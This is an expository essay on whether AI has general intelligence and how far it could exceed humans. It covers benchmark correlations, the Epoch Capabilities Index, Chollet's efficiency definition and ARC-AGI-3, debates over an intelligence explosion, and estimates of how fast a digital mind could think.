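| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
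| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

Scaling improved all three scores. Training models to reason brought a far larger gain in mathematics but did not replace the knowledge a larger model holds, and later models combine scaling with reasoning training.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Since September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models that do not reason at length has risen by 6. The gap probably overstates how much reasoning added, because developers also made reasoning models larger and moved most of their effort to them.

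It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways of thinking or makes them use old ones more reliably. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the original models already had the methods but seldom used them. The experiments used fairly small models. Also, a method that turns up once in hundreds of attempts is of little use to anyone who cannot tell which attempt is right.

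Developers have also connected models to tools such as web browsers and programs that run code. OpenAI's o3 scored 20 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools and 25 percent with them. Other software manages memory by selecting which text stays available to a model when a task produces more than the model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, scored 62.7 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own memory management.

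Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a redesign rather than scaling, because the model learns in a different way. Longer reasoning counts as scaling once a model has learned to do it, since developers need only allow more tokens. Tools and memory management are redesigns of the system around the network. Many developers have also divided the network into "experts", only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1-Zero, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This changes the network's organisation, but mainly to reduce the computation needed to run a large network.

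Improvements of this kind were important even before reasoning models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, but that growth in computation had contributed more to progress over the period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new model to pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment work, but does not say how much each contributed. "One design enlarged" describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 well but the step from GPT-4 to Astra poorly. Still, the methods developers added work across subjects, rather than being written separately for law, chemistry and programming, and most of them improve with more computation, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

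### One factor across benchmarks

Using the same method for every kind of work doesn't guarantee a general ability, because developers may still have to train models separately for each kind. If models have a general ability, those that score well on one benchmark should tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

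In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one weighted sum of benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation among models, more than any other. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a high value meant doing well across the benchmarks. A second, much weaker pattern barely stood out from noise. It combined skill at operating computers with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that showed it most were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

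Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance among 591 models. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models and concluded that benchmarks are more closely related than standard reporting assumes. They also found that the questions are not independent of one another. Many public models are altered copies of a few originals, so a large sample of models is less informative than its size suggests.

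The simplest explanation for a common factor across benchmarks is that newer models are better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this explanation with 19 models and five benchmarks. One factor explained 90 percent of the variance in scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. One factor still explained 77 percent of the variance, so a model that beats the trend on one benchmark tends to beat it on the others.

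Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024. The second group has just four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. He also cites as evidence an average correlation of −0.24 between the five benchmarks once the factor was removed. Removing the factor would produce nearly this result even if no model had specialised. When five tests count about equally towards a general score, what is left of each model's results must add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

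Shared training data could produce a common factor without any common ability. If models learned only separate facts, a model trained on twice as much text would still know more medicine, law and chess, and all its scores would rise together. Krakauer raises this possibility, noting that developers train on largely the same parts of the internet and work to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks. If the common cause is the amount of data and computation, the factor supports the claim that scaling brings broad gains, but it does not show that a single ability produces them.

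Epoch calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one ability governs all the scores, and a developer who raises it improves everything, as the compact hypothesis predicts. In the contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers can pay for it. Broad progress then lasts only as long as the funding does. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

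Researchers can test whether gains in one field carry over to another by training a model in the first and testing it in the second. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained otherwise similar models with and without computer code. Including code improved reasoning about ordinary language by about 8 percent and knowledge of the world by 4 percent, while performance on code rose twelvefold. A year later Maggie Huan and colleagues found that most models tuned for mathematics gained little in other fields, though gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than gains from training on worked solutions. In these experiments, gains carried over to other fields but were much smaller than those in the field the models were trained on.

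The newest evidence is more favourable to the deep world. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's claim that the model controls physical robots much better than its predecessors, even in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. An Anthropic employee predicted that the bitter lesson would hold for robotics too. However, these are the company's own results, and text and pictures of bottle caps in a model's training data can help it unscrew one, even if it was never trained on that task.

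### The rise of the Epoch index

Once the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a stronger model could gain at most two points there. The Capabilities Index avoids this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. A model with capability *C* has an expected score of

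1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *d*, where *a* sets how quickly scores rise. Suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 125.8 should score about 8 percent on it, and a model at 167 about 85 percent.

Epoch gives those values for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the index rose by 17 points in the following 13 months, slightly faster than the trend since reasoning models appeared. This is good evidence that models kept improving across many tests, with no sign of levelling off.

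We can't use the index to measure how much more intelligent Astra is than GPT-4. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it could have chosen any other two numbers. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index also has no natural place for people, because a benchmark's difficulty depends on who takes it, and some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

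### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mismatch to last. They call human thinking "familiar" intelligence and AI "strange" intelligence. Strange intelligence is superhuman in some fields and poor in others, and even within one field it can show remarkable insight and make absurd mistakes. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that a machine need not become like a person before surpassing one. Anyone waiting for a system that is about as good as a human at everything may therefore fail to notice when one arrives that is far better at most things.

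Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had recognised it now gives it a ridiculous label. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to a set of pictures, attached the ridiculous labels, and trained a new program on them, which then recognised unaltered photographs reasonably well. The changes must therefore have contained real information about what the pictures show, which the programs use and people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence. They conclude that one silly mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent.

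They go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from us. A different design does make a different pattern of strengths likely, but a machine with uneven abilities can still surpass us in all of them. Whether people keep any advantage depends on how far the machine's weakest abilities improve.

The evidence since they wrote in February 2026 is mixed. They named manual dexterity and the interpretation of everyday scenes as weaknesses of AI, and Anthropic's robot results suggest that both weaknesses are shrinking. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to get better at a complicated board game by playing it, though people routinely improve this way. That test came before Astra and Fable 5.2. When Fable 5.2 appeared, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called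 it "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities.

### LeCun and Hassabis at Davos

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about whether people have general intelligence. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both said that language models in their current form would not match human intelligence, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). LeCun said they never would. He thinks language is easy compared with the physical world, and that a system can't plan unless it can predict what its actions will cause. His evidence was that models can pass the bar exam, but we still have no household robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere.

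LeCun argued in talks in 2023 that a language model's errors compound as it writes. If a model has a probability *e* of making an error at each token, the probability that a text of *n* tokens has no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 percent, this probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens but only 0.004 percent for 1,000. The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. But reasoning models, which write many thousands of tokens, notice and correct errors, and writing longer answers makes them more accurate.

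Earlier work also gave evidence that a model can learn how a small world works from symbols alone. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves fitted the altered position. Othello is far simpler than a kitchen. The robot results of November 2026 challenge LeCun more directly, because he had treated robots as the clearest case of what language models cannot do. Those results have not produced a household robot, and they don't refute his statement that nobody will reach human level by training on text alone, since Fable 5.2 also works from camera images.

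Hassabis was milder, putting the chance of human-level AI within the decade at 50 percent and saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The missing abilities he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also wants a machine to come up with important conjectures, which he considers much harder than proving other people's.

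Reasoning has improved most since then. OpenAI reports that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. People posed the problems in all these cases, so the results do not meet Hassabis's demand for original conjectures. His point about continuous learning also still holds, if Epoch's board game is a fair test. His forecast is compatible with everything that has happened, partly because he did not say what would count as a breakthrough.

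### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal Nature early in 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the university, summarises their case. They define general intelligence as competence in many fields, with real depth in each, and they point out that no individual person is perfect or can do everything. They then sort the evidence into three levels:

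1. Ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and problem solving at doctoral level in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes.

The four argue that models had reached the first two levels, and that we would call any person who did so intelligent without requiring the third. They reject the objection that models lack bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories and biases too.

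Hassabis could accept all of this evidence and still deny the conclusion, because he requires one system to have every mental ability found anywhere in humanity, including those of its greatest scientists and artists. The San Diego group requires only as much generality as one ordinary person has. By that standard, continuous learning may not be essential. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests and nobody doubted that he had a general human mind. But he had already learned from experience for 27 years, and after the surgery he couldn't live on his own.

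Results since the article have strengthened its case for expert-level performance, and the solutions to problems in mathematics and physics go beyond what most experts achieve. These results fall short of the third level because none has changed its field as relativity changed physics. The four scholars also leave open how far models can improve, since they treat superintelligence as a separate matter. A model could meet their definition of general intelligence whether the next hundredfold increase in computation brought large gains or very small ones.

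## Chollet's claim that intelligence has an optimum

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence has a maximum. In a social media post circulating by April 2026, he called it a misconception to treat intelligence as unbounded, like height, and described it as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes the post and accepts that intelligence is nothing like height, but disputes most of the rest.

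The post makes fun of predictions that future AI will have an IQ of 10,000. IQ scores rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Only about one person in 76 billion should reach 200, so a score of 10,000 has no meaning. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes a more careful version of the unbounded view from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and the total has no maximum.

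### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

The ratio comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which Chollet objects to judging machines by their skill alone. Developers can reach almost any level of skill by building knowledge into a program or giving it unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with an ability that is also useful for other tasks. A chess program doesn't need that ability, because its developers supplied the intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. In his view, the mind is neither a collection of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate that can learn anything.

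With simplified symbols, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* × *s* × Σ *p* × *G* / (*K* + *E*) ].

The average covers the tasks in a chosen scope. For each task, *s* is the level of skill the system has to reach and *w* is how much we value that skill. The sum runs over the courses of training that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. The other three quantities compare pieces of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

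- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the simplest rule fitting the training examples leaves out.
- *K* is the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- *E* is the new and relevant information that the system took in during training.

Suppose two learners master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both started with a fifth of the solution built in. One takes in the remaining 0.8 and forgets none of it, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The other keeps forgetting and has to take in 2.8 before it succeeds, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. If the skill and its value both count as 1, the first learner is three times as intelligent at this task. The formula doesn't include the time or computation the learners used. Chollet discusses those kinds of efficiency separately.

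### Whether there is a best possible learner

Some learning tasks have an optimum. Suppose a learner must identify one of 1,024 equally likely rules by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question halves the number of remaining rules, so ten questions are enough, and no learner can reliably manage with fewer. A careless learner might need hundreds. A person who knows to halve the remaining rules with each question would do as well on this task as a superintelligence.

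The optimum changes if the rules are not equally likely. If half of all games used the same rule, a learner that asked about that rule first would often finish after one question. A best learner therefore exists only for a given set of tasks with given probabilities, so Chollet's formula needs a scope. Towell uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that the human "ball" is round only in the directions that evolution tested. The theorem doesn't prove this about a world with patterns, but Towell needs only the weaker claim, which few researchers would deny, that people's inborn assumptions suit some real tasks better than others.

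Towell takes the overall optimum to be Solomonoff's method of prediction. No computer can run that method, and Legg's theorems rule out a best predictor among those a computer can run. An optimum can exist even if no real mind can reach it, but then nobody can say how close a real mind can come.

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, also uses an optimum, but to define an intelligence above ours. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes superintelligence as flawless at picking out the important features of data and predicting everything that isn't random. People fall short of this definition because we miss some patterns.

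### How close people are to the optimum

Towell reads Chollet as saying that people are already near the optimum, and agrees with him about learning from few examples. As evidence, Towell cites a human score of about 85 percent on Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues found lower average human scores of 76 percent on the easier public set and 64 percent on the harder one.

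High human scores on ARC-AGI-1 would not show that people are near an optimum. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, so the test suits people better than a random set of problems would. He also calls it the most basic test possible of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so Towell's statement that AI systems score much lower than people is no longer true.

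People do learn language from far fewer words than machines need. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla learned from about 14,000 times as many tokens. This shows how inefficient Chinchilla was compared with a child, but it doesn't show how much more efficient than a child the best possible learner would be.

On some simple tasks, people are far from the optimum. In the Monty Hall game, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the player may then stay or switch. Switching wins two times in three. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder had pigeons and students play a version of this game repeatedly. The pigeons switched about a third of the time on the first day and 96 percent of the time after a month. The students' switching rate rose only from 57 to 66 percent over 200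 games, although 200 results are plenty to show that switching is better.

A student who kept a tally of wins would have noticed the advantage quickly. Chollet could therefore say that the students lacked a good record of the games, not intelligence. This defence works only if memory and intelligence are separable, but his latest test suggests they are not.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

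ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* sums up the purpose of the tests in the question "how quickly can you learn new skills?" ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best AI models scored below 1 percent at the launch. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence.

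The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Under the launch rules, the testers divided a human baseline for each level by the number of actions the machine took and squared the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 percent. A machine that takes fewer actions than the baseline gets no extra credit.

The rapid improvement came within six months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, and 99.9 percent with another (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The lower score came from the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for comparisons because it treats every company's models alike. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which added OpenAI's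 own memory management. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence.

Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. If it completed every level, it took about a quarter more actions than the baseline, but it may instead have failed some levels. With OpenAI's memory management, it matched the baseline almost everywhere. Changing only how the model's memory was handled thus made it a much more efficient learner. A system that loses track of what it has tried must try it again, as the forgetful learner in the earlier example did. If better memory improves the conversion ratio itself, a machine with perfect recall would have an advantage in intelligence as Chollet defines it, as well as in equipment.

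A score of 99.9 percent doesn't show whether people are near the optimum, because a machine that needed half as many actions as the baseline would score no higher than one that matched it. Raw action counts would be more useful evidence. If later models regularly needed far fewer actions than the best human players, that would show that people are well short of the optimum on a test of the ability Chollet has in mind.

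The test also measures only what happens during the game. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text beforehand, and developers can train a model on similar games before it takes the test. In the 2019 formula, that knowledge and experience would go into the denominator and lower the result. Astra's score shows that it can learn new games as efficiently as people do, but not that it needed as little preparation as they do.

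### What a bounded ratio leaves open

Even if people were near the optimum, a machine could still achieve far more than they do, just as a steam engine at its maximum efficiency can do more work with more fuel. Suppose a person needs ten examples to learn a typical pattern in some field, and the best possible learner needs five. The conversion ratio can then at most double. Someone who sees 10,000 cases in a career learns 1,000 patterns, and the best possible learner would learn 2,000 from the same cases. But a machine no more efficient than the person could study ten million cases and learn a million patterns. Even a machine with a tenth of the person's efficiency would learn 100,000 patterns from those ten million cases.

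Later patterns are usually rarer and less useful than earlier ones, so performance would improve less than these numbers suggest. Hoffmann's formula for language models takes this into account. Using the same text twice as efficiently has the same effect as having twice as much text, and reduces the part of the loss due to limited data by 18 percent. Having a thousand times as much text reduces it by 86 percent.

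Some improvement needs no further experience. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules needs only time to work it out. Chollet's formula leaves out computation, so thinking further ahead does not raise the score. His claim is therefore compatible with a speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster.

Chollet grants that machines will have greater speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he plays these down as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", such as notebooks and databases. This resembles Deutsch's argument that people can extend their minds with any equipment a machine might have. The argument is convincing for storing facts, since a cheap phone can hold more text than anyone could memorise.

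Towell answers that people can store information in a notebook but still can't think about all of it at once. He puts the limit of conscious attention at about seven items, though many psychologists now think it is nearer four. Someone who writes down 500 variables must still relate them a few at a time, and Towell argues that they could not see a pattern involving all 500 at once.

This is too strong, because people can work out many such patterns step by step. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of eight switches are up. Knowing the positions of any seven switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, since the eighth can always reverse the result. Yet a person can work it out by going through the switches in order, remembering only whether the number of up switches so far is odd or even. Discovering the rule is harder than applying it, but someone who thinks of counting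 the up switches can discover it too.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. He believes it succeeded because it considers thousands of interactions at once, which people can't do. But AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, relates the amino acids in twos and threes and repeats the process through dozens of layers. A person could in principle do each of these small calculations by hand, so the program's advantage is better described as the enormous number of steps it performs than as a kind of thought people are incapable of. A notebook still doesn't give people that advantage. AlphaFold also learned from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, so it solved a problem that had defeated people for decades despite having a poor conversion ratio.

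Towell's point about hunches is harder to answer. An experienced mechanic may feel that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Towell suggests that the mechanic's brain has unconsciously found a pattern too complex for conscious thought, so the mechanic notices it only as a feeling. If Towell is right, people learn things they can't reason about, and a mind that could reason about them would get more from the same experience. But mistaken hunches feel just as convincing, so the feeling alone doesn't prove there is a pattern behind it.

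Towell concludes that minds have different shapes, with strengths in some directions and weaknesses in others, and that "there is no roundest ball". Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scores, this doesn't rule out machines that surpass us. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes this point with a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The parody argues that it makes no sense to call a machine larger than a human because size can mean height, weight or many other things, but a container ship is larger than a person by all of these measures.

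### The essay against an intelligence explosion

Chollet had argued against runaway machine intelligence long before he compared intelligence to a ball. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), he wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He doubted that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up in the wild, without human company, never develop human intelligence.

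In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky agreed that no mind works independently of its surroundings, but argued that some minds work in many more surroundings than others. Evolution never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they can do it because the Moon is enough like the Earth for what they have learned to remain useful. He expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aircraft, even if the part of the brain that controls movement could never adapt to eight arms.

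Yudkowsky explains the children differently. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could produce a brain that needs company to develop properly, much as the visual cortex needs light. We therefore can't tell from their cases how much of human intelligence is stored in the culture, or whether an engineer could build a mind that doesn't need such an upbringing. The evidence is also poor, because many of these children had suffered severe neglect, and some may have been disabled from birth.

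The essay's emphasis on culture also weakens its later argument that intelligence has an optimum. If human achievements owe so much to tools, schooling and the work of earlier generations, our efficiency as individual learners explains only a small part of them. Machines that shared everything they learned could build a larger culture than ours without learning from experience any more efficiently than we do.

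Chollet also argued that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves, because only civilisation can do so. He thought this would hold even for superhuman AIs. In the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader objected that the same reasoning would rule out solving any problem that nobody has solved yet. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) replies that the team behind Claude has built something that outperforms each team member in many fields.

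Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and in three days surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. He saw no sharp distinction between that process and the growth of human knowledge, since civilisation also taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". But Go can be simulated exactly, unlike medicine and most other fields that civilisation has had to teach itself.

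The essay's last argument is that progress meets growing obstacles. Chollet claimed that science and technology advance at a roughly steady pace even though the resources devoted to them grow exponentially, and he expected self-improving AI to do the same. The LessWrong reader considered this the only valid part of the essay and noted that Hanson had made the argument years earlier. There is good evidence for the obstacles. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the doubling continued, so in this case growing effort produced exponential progress rather than the steady pace Chollet described.

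## A human mind run on faster hardware

Chollet's ratio leaves out how fast a mind thinks. Speed is also the easiest property to imagine changing, because a faster mind requires no new ideas about thinking. Suppose engineers copied a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and ran the copy faster than the original. The copy would be a whole brain emulation, which reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary wouldn't count. It could imitate the writer's style but would have to invent any childhood memory the diary left out.

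Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers took nearly 40 years to get from the wiring diagram of a worm with 300 neurons to that of a fruit fly with 140,000. The thought experiment is still useful because it separates what faster hardware could add from what a new design could add.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

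*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three ways of surpassing a human mind. A speed superintelligence is simply faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than a human mind, but it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot.

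Which of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence helps most depends on the task. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner. Large groups also think slowly. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have spent months working out the procedures that put the assistant there. Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually create the other two. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one, provided it is capable of doing so given enough time.

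### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted how much speed alone could achieve. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours. Vinge thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. By the same reasoning, a very fast human mind might never have thoughts that come easily to a better-designed mind.

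The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to this kind of comparison in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He argued that people, unlike dogs, have passed the threshold beyond which a computing system can imitate any other, so no mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. A person who thought ten thousand times as fast would be impressive, but we could follow their history by playing it in extreme slow motion. This is the argument for completeness again, and a joke of Bostrom's shows its weakness.

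In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) proposed teaching twenty poodles the basic steps of a Turing machine. Coloured lights would give each dog its input, and the dog would answer by pushing with a paw. A powerful computer would run copies of the dogs' brains at great speed and follow the majority's answer, since bored dogs make mistakes. Given the right program, the dogs would perform feats of genius. One respondent objected that the proposal assumes somebody has already written a superintelligent program, which is the hard part. Bostrom agreed that the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs.

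With enough equipment, then, even poodles pass Aaronson's threshold, so the ability to follow any program can't be what separates us from dogs. A more important difference is that people find new programs and pass them on. The world's dogs together live several hundred million years every year without adding anything to a common stock of knowledge. Human brains have changed little in the past few thousand years, yet people have continued to discover new mathematics and physics. Extra thinking time would therefore help a human mind far more than a dog's, as Aaronson's reply requires.

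It is harder to say how much one person could do with the extra time. Human progress came from many people who corrected each other's mistakes, and from young people who had not yet settled into their teachers' habits. Vinge guessed that a mind running a million times faster than normal would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would feel like about 57,000 years to that mind, far longer than any human mind has had to stay sane. A group of fast minds that could rest, disagree and start afresh would probably do better.

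### Neurons and transistors

According to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at 120 metres a second. Many of the brain's thinner fibres are much slower. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and electronic signals can travel at close to the speed of light, more than two million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres.

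Yudkowsky and Soares turn these figures into an estimate of how fast a digital mind could think, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on their book's website. They make three assumptions:

1. A transistor can switch a billion times a second.
2. Even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one firing takes a thousand switches, each of which has to wait for the one before.

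A computer could then carry out a million firings in a row each second (1,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000,000), which is 10,000 times as many as a neuron can. At this speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes and a fifty-year career would take less than two days.

The second assumption is too low for some neurons, but using Bostrom's figure of 200 would only reduce the advantage to 5,000. The third matters more because it covers the passage of a signal from one neuron to the next but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network with five to eight layers could closely reproduce when a detailed model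 of a cortical neuron would fire. If each layer takes about a hundred switches in a row, eight layers take 800, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares's guess is reasonable.

The estimate describes circuits that someone could build in principle, with enough transistors for every neuron to work at once. Existing computers simulate neurons much more slowly. In 2013, Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than the speed of calculation.

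Besides repeating human thoughts at high speed, a fast computer could use long chains of calculation to make the kind of judgement that people make at a glance. People recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neurons to fire one after another. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, points out that the brain must therefore do most quick thinking through many short calculations at the same time. A computer can perform hundreds of millions of steps in a row in half a second.

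### The energy needed to compute

Computers use energy, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered a minimum cost for one part of their work. A bit of memory holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which turns two possible states into one. The laws of thermodynamics allow this reduction in disorder only if at least as much disorder appears elsewhere, in the form of heat. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives the minimum energy as

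*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, the result is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

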